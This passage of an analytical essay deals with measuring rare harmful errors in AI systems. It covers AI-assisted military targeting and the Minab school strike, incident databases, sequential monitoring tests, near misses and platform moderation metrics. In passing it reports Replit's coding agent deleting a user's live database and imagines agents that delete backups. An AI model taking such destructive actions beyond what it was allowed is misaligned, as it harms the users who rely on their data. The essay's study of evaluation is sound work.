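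Hegseth is trying to field weapons faster. He issued a directive in October to speed up defences against drones, and a corrected version in November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, says the directive aims to reform lengthy approvals. Hegseth also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to begin operating by October 2027.

### Why the tests miss rare errors

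Live trials of weapons are expensive and sometimes dangerous, so testers can't run the tens of thousands needed to confirm a low error rate. The Department of Defense's manual relies on simulation for "infrequent and dangerous conditions". This is sensible, but testers have the least real data for checking the simulator in those conditions.

Opponents in a test may also be too predictable. The directive calls for adaptive adversaries, but the manual bases independent test data on existing scenarios, such as those used in defence planning. Fixed scenarios make it easier to compare two systems, but they can't include a tactic or coincidence that nobody foresaw.

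Data on civilians are harder still to obtain. To measure how often a system mistakes civilians for enemies, evaluators need many cases involving confirmed civilians. A test range has few schools or farm workers, and real strikes often leave the dead unidentified. The military also may not know which strikes involved AI. When reporters asked about strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon replied that it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press. Without that information, nobody can calculate an error rate for strikes that involved AI.

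The Pentagon has a good reason to classify a weapon's weaknesses, because an enemy could exploit them. But this secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether a test found no errors, found errors that someone fixed, or never took place.

Finally, software keeps changing after it is tested. The directive requires testers to confirm that a change hasn't degraded critical safety features, and the armed forces must watch for changes in the environment that call for more testing. It requires a new senior review only if the algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings "substantially differ" from those already approved. Ten small updates might each fall below that threshold but together produce a very different system.

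### Friendly aircraft

The USS Gettysburg's attack on two Navy jets in December 2024 had several causes. A laboratory test of each identification system might have shown that it met its specification. A test of the whole ship could have revealed much more:

| Problem | Test that could have revealed its effect |
|---|---|
| IFF was down without the watch team's knowledge | Switch IFF off and see whether the crew notices |
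| Link 16 had gaps | Interrupt the link while friendly jets are returning |
| A crew change | Continue the trial through a change of crew |
| Too little joint training | Use the strike group's own pilots and controllers |

Testers would have needed to deliberately create these four problems together, because if each occurs independently in one trial in ten, all four coincide in only one trial in 10,000. Such a test could have shown how the crew behaves in that situation, but not how often the situation arises at sea.

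It is less clear that a test would have stopped the Gettysburg from firing. Both identification systems had been failing for weeks, so the Navy already had evidence of a fault, as the coalition had of problems with its IFF before the 2003 Patriot shootdowns. Still, a test in degraded conditions could have shown how much more dangerous the faults made the ship, and the Navy might then have required a radio check before firing whenever IFF was unreliable. Directive 3000.09 also requires weapon interfaces to give "transparent feedback on system status", which the ship's watch team didn't have for IFF.

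Tests of American equipment can't cover every error that endangers American pilots. The US lost three F-15s over Kuwait in March 2026, and Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, initially said Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake. All six crew members survived. The Pentagon's test rules don't apply to Kuwait's forces. Only a joint exercise with Kuwaiti crews, using their own equipment and procedures, could have tested the whole process of identifying aircraft.

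Even less is known about the F-16 that an American aircraft shot down on 4 December 2026. The military's explanation so far is "incorrect targeting", which could mean a faulty sensor, a wrong label or a pilot's mistake. Each would require a different test, so it's too early to say what testers missed.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials. A UN mission later counted 157 and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026).

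The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Livingstone, shows that the building was once inside the base. A wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016.

These facts come from named organisations or from images that others can examine, but the explanation of why the missile hit the school rests largely on anonymous accounts and an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026) noted in September that the military had not officially acknowledged responsibility.

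The Los Angeles Times published the most detailed account, which The Decoder summarises. The official target database, MIDB, still listed the building as a naval facility. In 2019 an analyst recorded that the site had changed, but did so in a tool that was not connected to MIDB. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. MIDB dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years late. The New York Times reported that the images used for the strike were seven years old.

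American commanders can request *target vetting*, a check of the intelligence behind a target, but don't have to. It isn't clear whether anyone requested it for the school. Just Security cites reports that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. If so, better warnings alone would not have been enough.

Accounts of Maven's role differ. Bloomberg reported on the inquiry in September, and EconoTimes relays the finding that Maven recommended the school site as a target. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) likewise says the inquiry found that AI-assisted targeting contributed. But in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, sources say that people were at fault and that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets rather than fixed sites it already knows. Retired General David Petraeus believes a human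 made the final decision.

These accounts can all be true. Software could have passed on an old entry that people had failed to correct, and an officer could then have approved it. Several news outlets agree that the intelligence was outdated, but they may have relied on the same inquiry or the same officials, so their agreement is weaker evidence than several independent reports would be.

### Why an accuracy test would have missed it

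Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets from a database, and 1% of them, or ten, are no longer military because their entries are out of date. The software can score 1,000 out of 1,000 if evaluators use the database as ground truth, but it scores 990 if they check what is at each site today. Running more trials against the database will never reveal the ten errors, because the database contains them too.

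The manual requires evaluators to test on cases that developers haven't seen, but this may not reveal outdated entries, because the new cases can take their labels from the same database. Evaluators need to check those labels against other evidence, such as recent images or public records. Semafor cites a Reuters finding that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. If evaluators checked 300 random entries and found none out of date, they could be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the database was out of date.

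The strike might also have counted as a success in a test that measured the distance between the aim point and the impact. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the strike, told Military Times that the missile almost certainly hit the coordinates it was given. Whether the strike was an "unintended engagement" depends on how one reads the directive, because commanders apparently intended to destroy that building but not to attack a school. For a target-selection system, misidentifying the target has to count as a harmful error.

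Reporting on the inquiry also says that staff expected Maven to flag stale data. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data. Each side could therefore have left it to the other to test whether old entries trigger a warning. Without that test, the software could still pass a test of its recommendations, and staff could still pass a test of how they handle warnings.

An end-to-end exercise could have tested this in four steps:

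1. Put outdated entries for invented sites into a copy of the target database.
2. Record the corrections in a separate intelligence tool, as the analyst did in 2019.
3. Ask targeting staff to prepare strikes at wartime speed, using Maven as they normally would.
4. Count how many of the outdated targets receive final approval, and record who or what stopped the others.

This test would probably have exposed the missing connection even with a few dozen entries, because no correction in the separate tool would have reached the staff. Finding such a consistent fault takes far fewer trials than proving that a rare one is absent. But somebody has to think of testing the database as well as the software.

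It might also help if the software flagged any target whose latest image is more than a year old. But this rule could flag much of a target list. The Decoder reports that some target data for Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old. Old entries are often still correct, since naval bases, for example, seldom move, so commanders in a hurry might override the warnings. Testers would have to measure how often commanders override a correct warning.

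Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World. Suppose that an automated check finds eight of the ten outdated targets in the earlier example and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990. Staff would need to examine about 58 targets, which would take ten analysts about three hours at half an hour per target. That would be a large improvement for little delay, but two outdated targets would remain. The check could miss more in practice, particularly if it relies on the same old images. Central Command hasn't published an error rate for the new process.

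### The case for speed and the case against

The Pentagon argues that slow fielding also leads to deaths, because Iranian drones and missiles can strike before a test programme finishes. A spokesperson for its counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Hegseth also believes that cheap drones can defeat expensive weapons, as English longbows defeated French armour at Agincourt in 1415. On this view, a military that tests each new model for years will enter the next war with obsolete equipment.

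The argument for AI targeting software is that it helps people make better decisions as well as quicker ones. ABC 17 News reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, called Maven "revolutionary" because it replaced work spread across eight or nine systems. In a statement broadcast by Democracy Now!, Central Command's Admiral Brad Cooper said that AI can do in seconds work that took hours or days, and that humans will always decide what to shoot. The Minab case gives this argument some support, because the correction existed in 2019 and software that searched every intelligence system could have found it.

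Critics reply that a human decision offers little protection if nobody has time to check the evidence, a point witnesses made to Congress in September (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Just Security cites reports that the military selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times as many as it could have processed before Maven. That averages one every 86 seconds, which exaggerates the hurry because several teams can work at once and planners probably knew many fixed sites long before the war. But if staffing did not grow similarly, a tenfold increase still leaves about a tenth of the time for each target.

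A tenfold increase in targets could increase errors more than tenfold. Suppose that 1% of proposed targets are outdated and that staff catch 90% of these when they process 100 targets a day. They would approve one outdated target every ten days. At 1,000 targets a day and the same catch rate, they would approve one a day. If haste reduced the catch rate to 50%, they would approve five a day, which is 50 times the original rate.

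Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, thinks speed is only part of the problem. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. His criticism is compatible with wider use of AI, but it implies that the Pentagon should also pay for people to check the AI's output. Better testing would not satisfy other critics, who want to ban some autonomous weapons outright.

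The Pentagon's case is strongest for defence against incoming missiles and drones, where a delay of minutes can be fatal, and much weaker for a fixed building that has been in a database for years. Unless planners had reason to think the Minab site posed an immediate threat, they could have spent an hour looking at a recent image before firing.

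## Counting errors after release

Central Command could measure the error rate of its new targeting process only by counting errors in real use. The same is true of most systems whose errors are too rare to appear in a test. The calculation is simple:

field error rate = confirmed harmful errors / exposure

To calculate an error rate after release, somebody has to detect each error, people have to agree that it meets the definition of a harmful error, and somebody has to record how many decisions the system made in the same period. A software company can log every decision automatically but may never hear about the harm they cause. A military may investigate a bad strike at length but, like the Pentagon in Iraq, not know which other strikes involved AI.

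### Incident databases without exposure

The AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports, held about 1,200 incidents in October 2025. The number of incidents in such a database depends on three quantities:

reported incidents = true error rate × exposure × share of errors that people report

Suppose reports of coding agents deleting data rise from 20 to 60 in a year. If use of the agents also tripled, the error rate may not have changed. If use grew sixfold, the rate may have halved. If journalists just became more interested in these incidents, the count shows very little about the agents.

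*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checked the database against a better record. California requires companies that test driverless cars to report each collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the database never had more than four driverless-car incidents in a month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12. The paper also used each source to sort the months into phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two sources agreed on 15% of months, against about 10% expected by chance (kappa = 0.06).

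The comparison makes the database look a little worse than it is, since minor collisions seldom make the news. But anyone who relied on news reports to track the risk would have learned almost nothing about when it rose or fell. The number of incidents was flat, while incidents per mile appeared to fall, though that fall could have been due to chance.

Abraham and colleagues argue that experts who know an industry can still use incident data to judge whether a type of harm is rare or spreading. Pan and colleagues would use incident reports to classify causes, but not to estimate rates. Classifying causes seems the right use for them. When Replit's agent deleted a user's live database, other companies had good reason to check what their own agents can delete, even though nobody could say how often such deletions happen.

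Exposure can also be uncertain. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* estimates from Waymo's published milestones that its cars drove about 116 million miles in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026, and considers a range of 100 to 130 million. The cars had 648 reported crashes in that time, which is 6.5 per million miles if they drove 100 million miles and 5.0 if they drove 130 million. Chance makes a count of 648 uncertain by about 8% either way, which is less than the uncertainty from the mileage.

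### What it costs to detect a doubling

An operator with good records still has to judge whether a rise in errors is real. With the *sequential probability ratio test*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, the operator updates the evidence after each of the system's decisions and stops the test as soon as the evidence is strong enough to support a conclusion.

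Suppose that a system normally makes one harmful error per 100,000 decisions, and the operator wants to know if the rate has doubled to two. The operator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling (80% *power*). The test keeps a running score:

1. The score starts at 0. Each harmful error adds ln(2), or 0.693, because an error is twice as likely at the higher rate.
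2. Each decision without a harmful error subtracts about 0.00001, the difference between the two rates.
3. If the score reaches ln(0.80 / 0.05) = 2.77, the operator concludes that the rate has doubled.
4. If it falls to ln(0.20 / 0.95) = −1.56, the operator concludes that it hasn't.

If the rate really has doubled, the average change in the score per decision is:

0.00002 × 0.693 − 0.00001 = 0.00000386

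The test then ends at 2.77 in 80% of cases and at −1.56 in the other 20%, so the average final score is 0.8 × 2.77 − 0.2 × 1.56 = 1.91. Dividing this by the change per decision gives about 490,000 decisions. At two errors per 100,000, about ten harmful errors occur during the test, five more than at the old rate. (The true averages are somewhat higher, because the last error usually carries the score past the limit.)

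The test is still much cheaper than one with a fixed number of decisions:

| Test | Decisions needed | Harmful errors in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-size test for a doubling | 900,000 | 18 |
| Sequential test for a doubling | 490,000 | 10 |
| The same, if people detect only half of all errors | 990,000 | 20 |
| Sequential test for a tenfold rise | 19,000 | 2 |

Monitoring is therefore good at catching a sudden collapse in quality but can miss a modest decline for a long time. Detection time depends on the number of decisions. A platform that makes a million decisions a day would usually detect the doubling within a day, but a group of hospitals that triages 1,000 patients a day would need about 16 months.

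Delays in confirming errors add to the harm. If a system makes 100,000 decisions a day and each error takes 30 days to confirm, it makes another three million decisions before the operator has the evidence. At the doubled rate, those decisions include 60 more harmful errors.

An operator who restarts the test whenever it ends without an alarm will also get false alarms. If the rate hasn't changed, each test lasts about 440,000 decisions on average, and one in 20 ends in a false alarm. That is roughly one false alarm per 8.7 million decisions, or one every nine days for the platform with a million decisions a day. Raising the alarm limit would make false alarms less frequent, but more harmful errors would occur before a real alarm.

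### Near misses

Operators can get an earlier warning by counting *near misses*, events that could have caused serious harm but didn't. One example was the second missile from the USS Gettysburg, which passed just behind a friendly jet. Another is an unauthorised deletion that someone reverses from a backup.

Suppose near misses are 50 times as common as harmful errors and both rates double together. If the sequential test counts near misses, it needs only about 9,900 decisions to detect the change. Those decisions include, on average, about ten near misses and 0.2 harmful errors.

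The rate of near misses may not move with the rate of serious errors. A developer might fix a common, minor fault and halve the number of near misses without preventing a single serious error. People may also report fewer near misses because they are busy or fear blame.

The link is easiest to defend when a near miss and a harmful error begin in the same way and only a later safeguard separates them:

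harmful error rate = rate of dangerous acts × chance that the safeguard fails

A company can estimate how often an agent permanently destroys data by counting unauthorised deletions in its logs and measuring separately, in drills, how often its backups fail to restore data. If there are 50 such deletions per 100,000 sessions and one restoration in 50 fails, the estimate is one permanent loss per 100,000 sessions. This estimate is too low if backups fail more often after an agent's deletions than in the drills, as they would if the agent could delete the backups too.

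Without such a chain of events, the evaluator has to check the link between near misses and serious errors against data, for example by comparing whether sites or versions with more near misses also have more serious errors. This requires enough serious errors to compare, which counting near misses was meant to avoid. An industry that pools its records can do this sooner than a single company can.

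### 479 disengagements

Driverless-car testing has a well-documented event of this kind, the *disengagement*, in which a test car leaves autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues, whose comparison of four companies the first section mentioned, also asked whether the companies' cars had improved between December 2017 and November 2019. For each company, they modelled the number of disengagements in a month as:

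expected disengagements = miles driven that month × exp(α + β × month)

Here α sets the company's starting rate of disengagements per mile, and β is the trend in that rate. If β is negative, the rate is falling. Multiplying the rate by mileage keeps a company from looking worse just because it drives more.

The basic version of this model is a Poisson model, which assumes that disengagements occur independently. In practice they may cluster, for example when a software fault or a week of heavy rain causes several. Monthly counts then vary more than the model predicts, and a chance run of good months can look like progress. Pan and colleagues measured this extra variation, called *overdispersion*, with a ratio that is about 1 if the Poisson assumption holds. They multiplied each standard error by the square root of the ratio.

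| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Overdispersion | Change in rate per month (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | 2.03 | −2.1% (−5.1% to +1.0%) |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | 1.09 | −7.0% (−9.1% to −4.7%) |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | 2.99 | −13.6% (−20.4% to −6.2%) |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | 1.12 | +0.8% (−3.6% to +5.5%) |

Waymo's trend was −0.021, with a standard error of 0.011 before the correction and 0.016 after it. The 95% interval just reached zero before the correction and clearly includes zero after it, so the apparent improvement can't be distinguished from no change. Cruise and Pony AI still show an improvement. The correction doesn't identify the cause of the extra variation, which could also be a change in routes or in the fleet.

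Despite this result, Waymo's cars may still have been improving, since the data are also compatible with a fall of 5% a month. Waymo had the lowest rate of the four over the whole period, and its much larger recent record of injury crashes is better evidence of safety. Pan and colleagues conclude only that Waymo should have kept monitoring rather than announced progress.

Disengagements are also an imperfect warning sign of crashes. Pan and colleagues point out that the count excludes dangerous behaviour when nobody takes over. The rate can also rise with a nervous safety driver or fall with a complacent one, even if the software hasn't changed. The researchers advise against adding disengagements to collisions without a model of how severe each is.

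### Medical devices and high-risk AI

Few industries have to publish their exposure as California's driverless-car testers do. Most reporting rules produce a list of bad events.

In the United States, manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), usually within 30 days, when they learn that a medical device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report malfunctions that would probably cause such harm if they happened again, so the rules cover some near misses. The FDA publishes the reports but warns that people can't use the number of reports to work out how often a device causes harm, because many events go unreported and the reports don't include how often the device is used.

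Suppose the FDA receives ten reports of missed tumours for a program that has read a million scans. If doctors and manufacturers report every miss, the miss rate is one in 100,000 scans. If they report only one miss in 20, it is one in 5,000. Under-reporting may be especially common for AI, because a program that overlooks a tumour still produces a normal-looking result. Someone has to discover the tumour later and connect the miss with the software.

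In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use. It asked about metrics, data sources, how people interact with the software, and what should trigger a response when performance changes. These are the right questions, because a hospital can measure an error rate by following up a sample of all its scans, but not by only filing reports. But the request didn't require anyone to do any monitoring.

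The EU's AI Act requires providers of *high-risk* systems to report *serious incidents* to the authorities. High-risk is a legal category that includes some AI used in policing, hiring and essential services. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers generally have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, or 10 days for a death. The Act does not cover purely military systems, and most incidents involving medical devices remain under separate EU rules.

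The duty to report incidents still appears to start formally on 2 August 2026, the date set in the original Act. The EU has since amended the Act, with the Council's final approval in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the new main deadline as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and August 2028 for another group. These dates apply to requirements such as risk management, data governance and human oversight, while the duty to report incidents is in a different chapter. In practice, authorities may receive few reports before December 2027, because providers don't yet have to meet the main requirements for high-risk systems.

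Once reports arrive, they will show how many errors were reported, but not how many decisions the systems made. Under the Act, providers are also expected to collect data on how their systems perform in use, so some will know the number of decisions. Regulators could calculate a rate by asking for that number with each report.

### Error rates that platforms publish

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) supplies a template with fields for accuracy, precision (positive predictive value) and recall (sensitivity). The largest platforms report every six months, and the first reports to use the template cover July to December 2025.

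*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures from eight platforms, six of which appear here. The last column is derived from the other three, as explained below, and isn't in the platforms' reports.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
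| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |

If a platform calculated all three figures from one set of items, they determine what share of those items broke its rules:

share = (1 − accuracy) / ((1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision)

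The numerator is the share of all items that the system got wrong. The denominator is the number of misses and false flags per violating item.

By this calculation, nearly everything in TikTok's set broke the rules, while almost nothing in Facebook's did. Facebook's higher accuracy probably reflects a set full of harmless posts, which are easy to get right, so it isn't evidence that its system is better. Snapchat's figures can't come from a single set, because a system with its precision and recall would be at least about 90% accurate. Snapchat may have averaged results from several systems or countries.

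Taken literally, YouTube's reported recall for user content means that its automation missed more than 99.8% of violations, although YouTube reported a recall of 99.96% for advertisements. A system that never flagged anything would also be about 98.9% accurate on such a set of content. A different definition of recall is a more likely explanation than a system that barely works, but readers can't tell which is true from the number.

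The template allows such differences. It asks platforms to explain their choice of indicator, but the instructions for these fields don't prescribe how to draw the sample or who decides the correct answers. Each platform also applies its own rules, so removing the same post can be correct on one platform and a false positive on another. Platforms were supposed to break the figures down by language, but Trujillo and colleagues found that Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke them down by country instead, X covered only seven of the EU's 24 official languages, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

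Reports from the same platform can also be hard to compare. TikTok (2025) reported removing about 27.8 million items in the first half of 2025. For the second half, the trade site Global Dating Insights reported 112 million, a total that included comments for the first time. For the first half of 2026, Drecksler (2026) gives about 104 million, 94.1% of them removed without human review. A reader who didn't know that comments had been added might conclude that violations on TikTok had quadrupled within a year.

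TikTok's second-half report allows a rough estimate of wrongful removals. Automated systems handled 93.8% of the removals, and later checks confirmed 97.6% of the automated decisions. If the checks covered a representative sample, the other 2.4% would be about 2.5 million wrongful removals in six months. This estimate is more useful than most platforms' figures, although it depends on TikTok's own reviewers.

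Basic counts also conflict. Platforms must send a record of each moderation decision to a public EU database. For July to December 2025, Trujillo and colleagues found about 170,000 actions in the database that YouTube took against user content on its own initiative under its terms of service. YouTube reported 30 million for the same period. The European Commission says that people can now easily compare the volume of decisions across platforms in areas such as scams and the protection of minors. The common format helps, but these comparisons are unreliable if the counts are wrong, and they don't measure how often the decisions were mistaken.

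Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, calls the accuracy indicators published so far essentially meaningless. He gives the example of Meta, whose actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in one quarter of 2024 to 66.6 million. The count doesn't show whether users posted more of it, the system got better at finding it, or the system began to block innocent posts. Appeals provide some evidence, but it is biased, as an earlier section explained. Davy wants platforms to have people judge samples of content and to publish the resulting precision and recall. The new template includes those measures for automated systems, so part of his demand has been met on paper. It still needs a common method for measuring them, such as the review of random samples described earlier.

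### When an update makes the evidence out of date

Like test results, field evidence can become out of date when a system is updated. Pan and colleagues advise developers to document each change to the model, prompts, policies, tools or workflows, and to retest whatever the change affects.

Developers lose most of their evidence if they treat every change as a new system. Suppose a company updates its agent monthly, and the agent makes a million decisions a month. After a year without a harmful error, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful errors is one in four million decisions for the whole year, but about one in 330,000 for the latest version alone. The company can apply the full-year figure to the current version only if it can show that the updates changed nothing relevant.

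Version records can keep some of the older evidence usable. If the log stores the model, prompt, tools and permissions behind each decision, an evaluator can identify which decisions an update could have affected. For example, after changing the tool that issues refunds, a company might restart the count for refunds but keep the count for deletions. Keeping the deletion count is reasonable but not certain to be valid, because a new tool description can change how a language model behaves on other tasks. The company could check by retesting the system on stored deletion tasks.

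Version records also reveal problems that an average hides. If a new version handles 5% of decisions and makes ten times as many errors as the old one, the overall error rate rises by only 45%. Counting each version separately shows the full tenfold rise. Pan and colleagues would extend this to self-modifying agents by treating each change an agent keeps as a new version that needs independent testing.

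A *gradual rollout* limits the harm while new evidence accumulates. Suppose a service makes a million decisions a day, errors take a week to confirm, and a faulty update raises the error rate to ten per 100,000. About 700 harmful errors occur in the first week if everyone receives the update at once, but if only 1% of users receive it, about seven occur among them. The company should choose those users at random and keep the old version running for the rest. It can then compare the two versions under the same conditions and quickly withdraw the new one if it does worse.

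Limiting a release to a small share of traffic makes small changes slower to detect. At 1% of traffic, the sequential test for a doubling takes about 49 days, and many developers would have released another update by then. A company can expand the rollout in stages, but each stage exposes more people to any fault that the previous stage was too small to reveal.

American medical device rules offer another way to handle updates. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test each one. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Such a plan works best for predictable changes, such as retraining a program on scans from a new type of machine. It is much less suited to replacing the language model inside an agent, because few developers could list in advance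 which of the agent's decisions will change.

Gradual rollout is also less suited to decisions where the most serious errors occur only in rare situations. A navy could install new identification software on one ship first, but that ship might never have to identify a friendly jet with a broken transponder. If the software misidentifies such jets, the trial would not reveal the fault, and the navy would install the same software on the rest of the fleet.

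## Deciding on deployment when the error rate cannot be shown

A navy in that position can't show that the software meets the error rate it wants, but it still has to decide whether to install it. If it doesn't, it keeps the old system, which also makes errors. Four policies have serious supporters: using the AI if it outperforms people, widening its authority gradually, requiring a written safety case, and refusing to delegate some decisions at all.

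### Outperforming the people it replaces

Supporters of this policy see little sense in waiting for proof that a machine makes fewer than one harmful error per 10,000 decisions if people make one per 1,000. Waymo's injury record is probably their best example. But a fair comparison has three requirements that are easy to miss.

Human and AI error rates can be compared fairly only if people and the AI judge the same cases. Suppose that 90% of cases are easy, and that people err in 0.1% of easy cases and 5% of hard ones, or 0.59% overall. Suppose also that an AI system errs in 0.2% of easy cases and 8% of hard ones, so it is worse at both. If the AI handles only the easy cases, its error rate of 0.2% will look about three times better than the overall human rate.

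The evaluator must also score decisions made with and without the AI system by the same reference standard. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) reported that Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, had counted 71 to 139 civilians killed in Somalia since 2007, while the U.S. military's official count was two. Anyone who used Airwars' count for older strikes and the military's for AI-assisted ones could find a 97% fall in civilian deaths even if the true number had not changed.

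Finally, the evaluator has to choose a non-inferiority margin before seeing the results, as the MASAI researchers did. Comparing a system with people is often the right test, but it doesn't make rare errors easier to measure. Suppose that people make one harmful error per 10,000 decisions and the AI's true rate is the same. For an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the AI's rate is at most 10% higher than the human rate, a trial would need about 1,400 harmful errors in each group, which means 14 million decisions per group. A margin that allows the rate to double would reduce this to about 26 errors and 260,000 decisions per group. That is still far more than the 30,000 error-free decisions needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000, partly because the human rate is uncertain too.

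### Fewer errors per decision, more errors in total

Even a system that clearly outperforms people can do more harm than they did:

harmful errors = error rate × number of decisions

If officers approve 1,000 strikes a year and 2% are wrong, they make 20 errors. If AI halves the error rate but the number of strikes rises to 10,000 a year, there are 100 errors. To keep the number of errors constant, the error rate has to fall by the same factor as the number of decisions rises.

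This matters only where the software changes how many decisions people make. An emergency department will see roughly the same number of patients whatever software rates them, but a military can attack more targets and a platform can ban more users when each decision takes less work. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of that war, or about 340 a day. Even an error rate of one in 1,000 would have meant about 13 wrongly identified targets.

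The extra decisions may also do good, and more strikes might end a war sooner. But the extra targets may be worse than the original ones, because planners usually start with the targets they know best. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* cites a Washington Post investigation of the war in Gaza, which found that Israel used AI to generate targets after exhausting a list compiled over several years. Israel also reportedly raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept per senior Hamas member from one to 15, so the effect of the AI is hard to isolate. The Israeli military says human analysts make the final decision and comply with the law. An evaluator should report errors per month as well as per decision, and score the extra decisions separately.

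### Did Project Maven reduce civilian harm?

Palantir says the technology in its Maven Smart System is critical to protecting civilians. Its engineers have demonstrated a tool that searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and homes. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the tool always checks the military's No Strike List, which can be out of date, and users choose what other data to search and how far from the target to look. CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* suggests other uses of AI, such as sending an alert when someone enters the target area or comparing new images with those used for the original estimate of civilian casualties.

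These are sensible ideas, and the image comparison addresses the kind of failure that led to the Minab school strike. But a demonstration shows only what the software can find. Any reduction in civilian deaths also depends on which checks users run and what they do with the results.

In November 2026, Shabibi's analysis for The Intercept and Airwars compared strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the main figures, from which the deaths per strike follow:

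| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the old rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of harmful strikes rose from about nine in 64 to about 32 in 153, which could be due to chance. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, a difference at least that large would arise roughly one time in four.

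The rules for strikes also changed in March 2017, when President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of "active hostilities," according to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*. The military could then kill anyone it deemed a member of the insurgent group Al Shabaab, whereas during most of the Obama years it could target suspected members only if it judged them a threat to the United States. Shabibi adds that commanders no longer needed near certainty that they would harm no civilians, and that lower-ranking officers could approve strikes. The new rules could explain the entire increase. They took effect nine months before Maven arrived, so even the "before" period mixes two sets of rules.

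It isn't clear how much the troops used Maven either. According to Lawfare, special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. If it stayed disconnected for long, the comparison is weak evidence for or against AI. The result also might not apply to today's Maven, because the journalist Katrina Manson, whose book Shabibi cites, reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain.

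Shabibi claims that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but doesn't claim that it caused the deaths. That conclusion seems right. Maven may still help, but people who would deploy it on the grounds that it outperforms human targeting haven't yet shown that it does.

To find out, the Pentagon could introduce the software in randomly chosen units first, keep the strike rules the same, record which strikes used it, and have the same investigators examine every report of civilian harm. Its existing records fall well short of this. Airwars recounts that after the February 2024 strikes in Iraq, Central Command's chief technology officer said publicly that Maven had helped identify the targets. Central Command later said it "did not know", according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026). Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department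 Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon has since cut staff working on civilian protection and scrapped a records database. Both changes will make a later comparison harder.

### Letting authority grow with evidence

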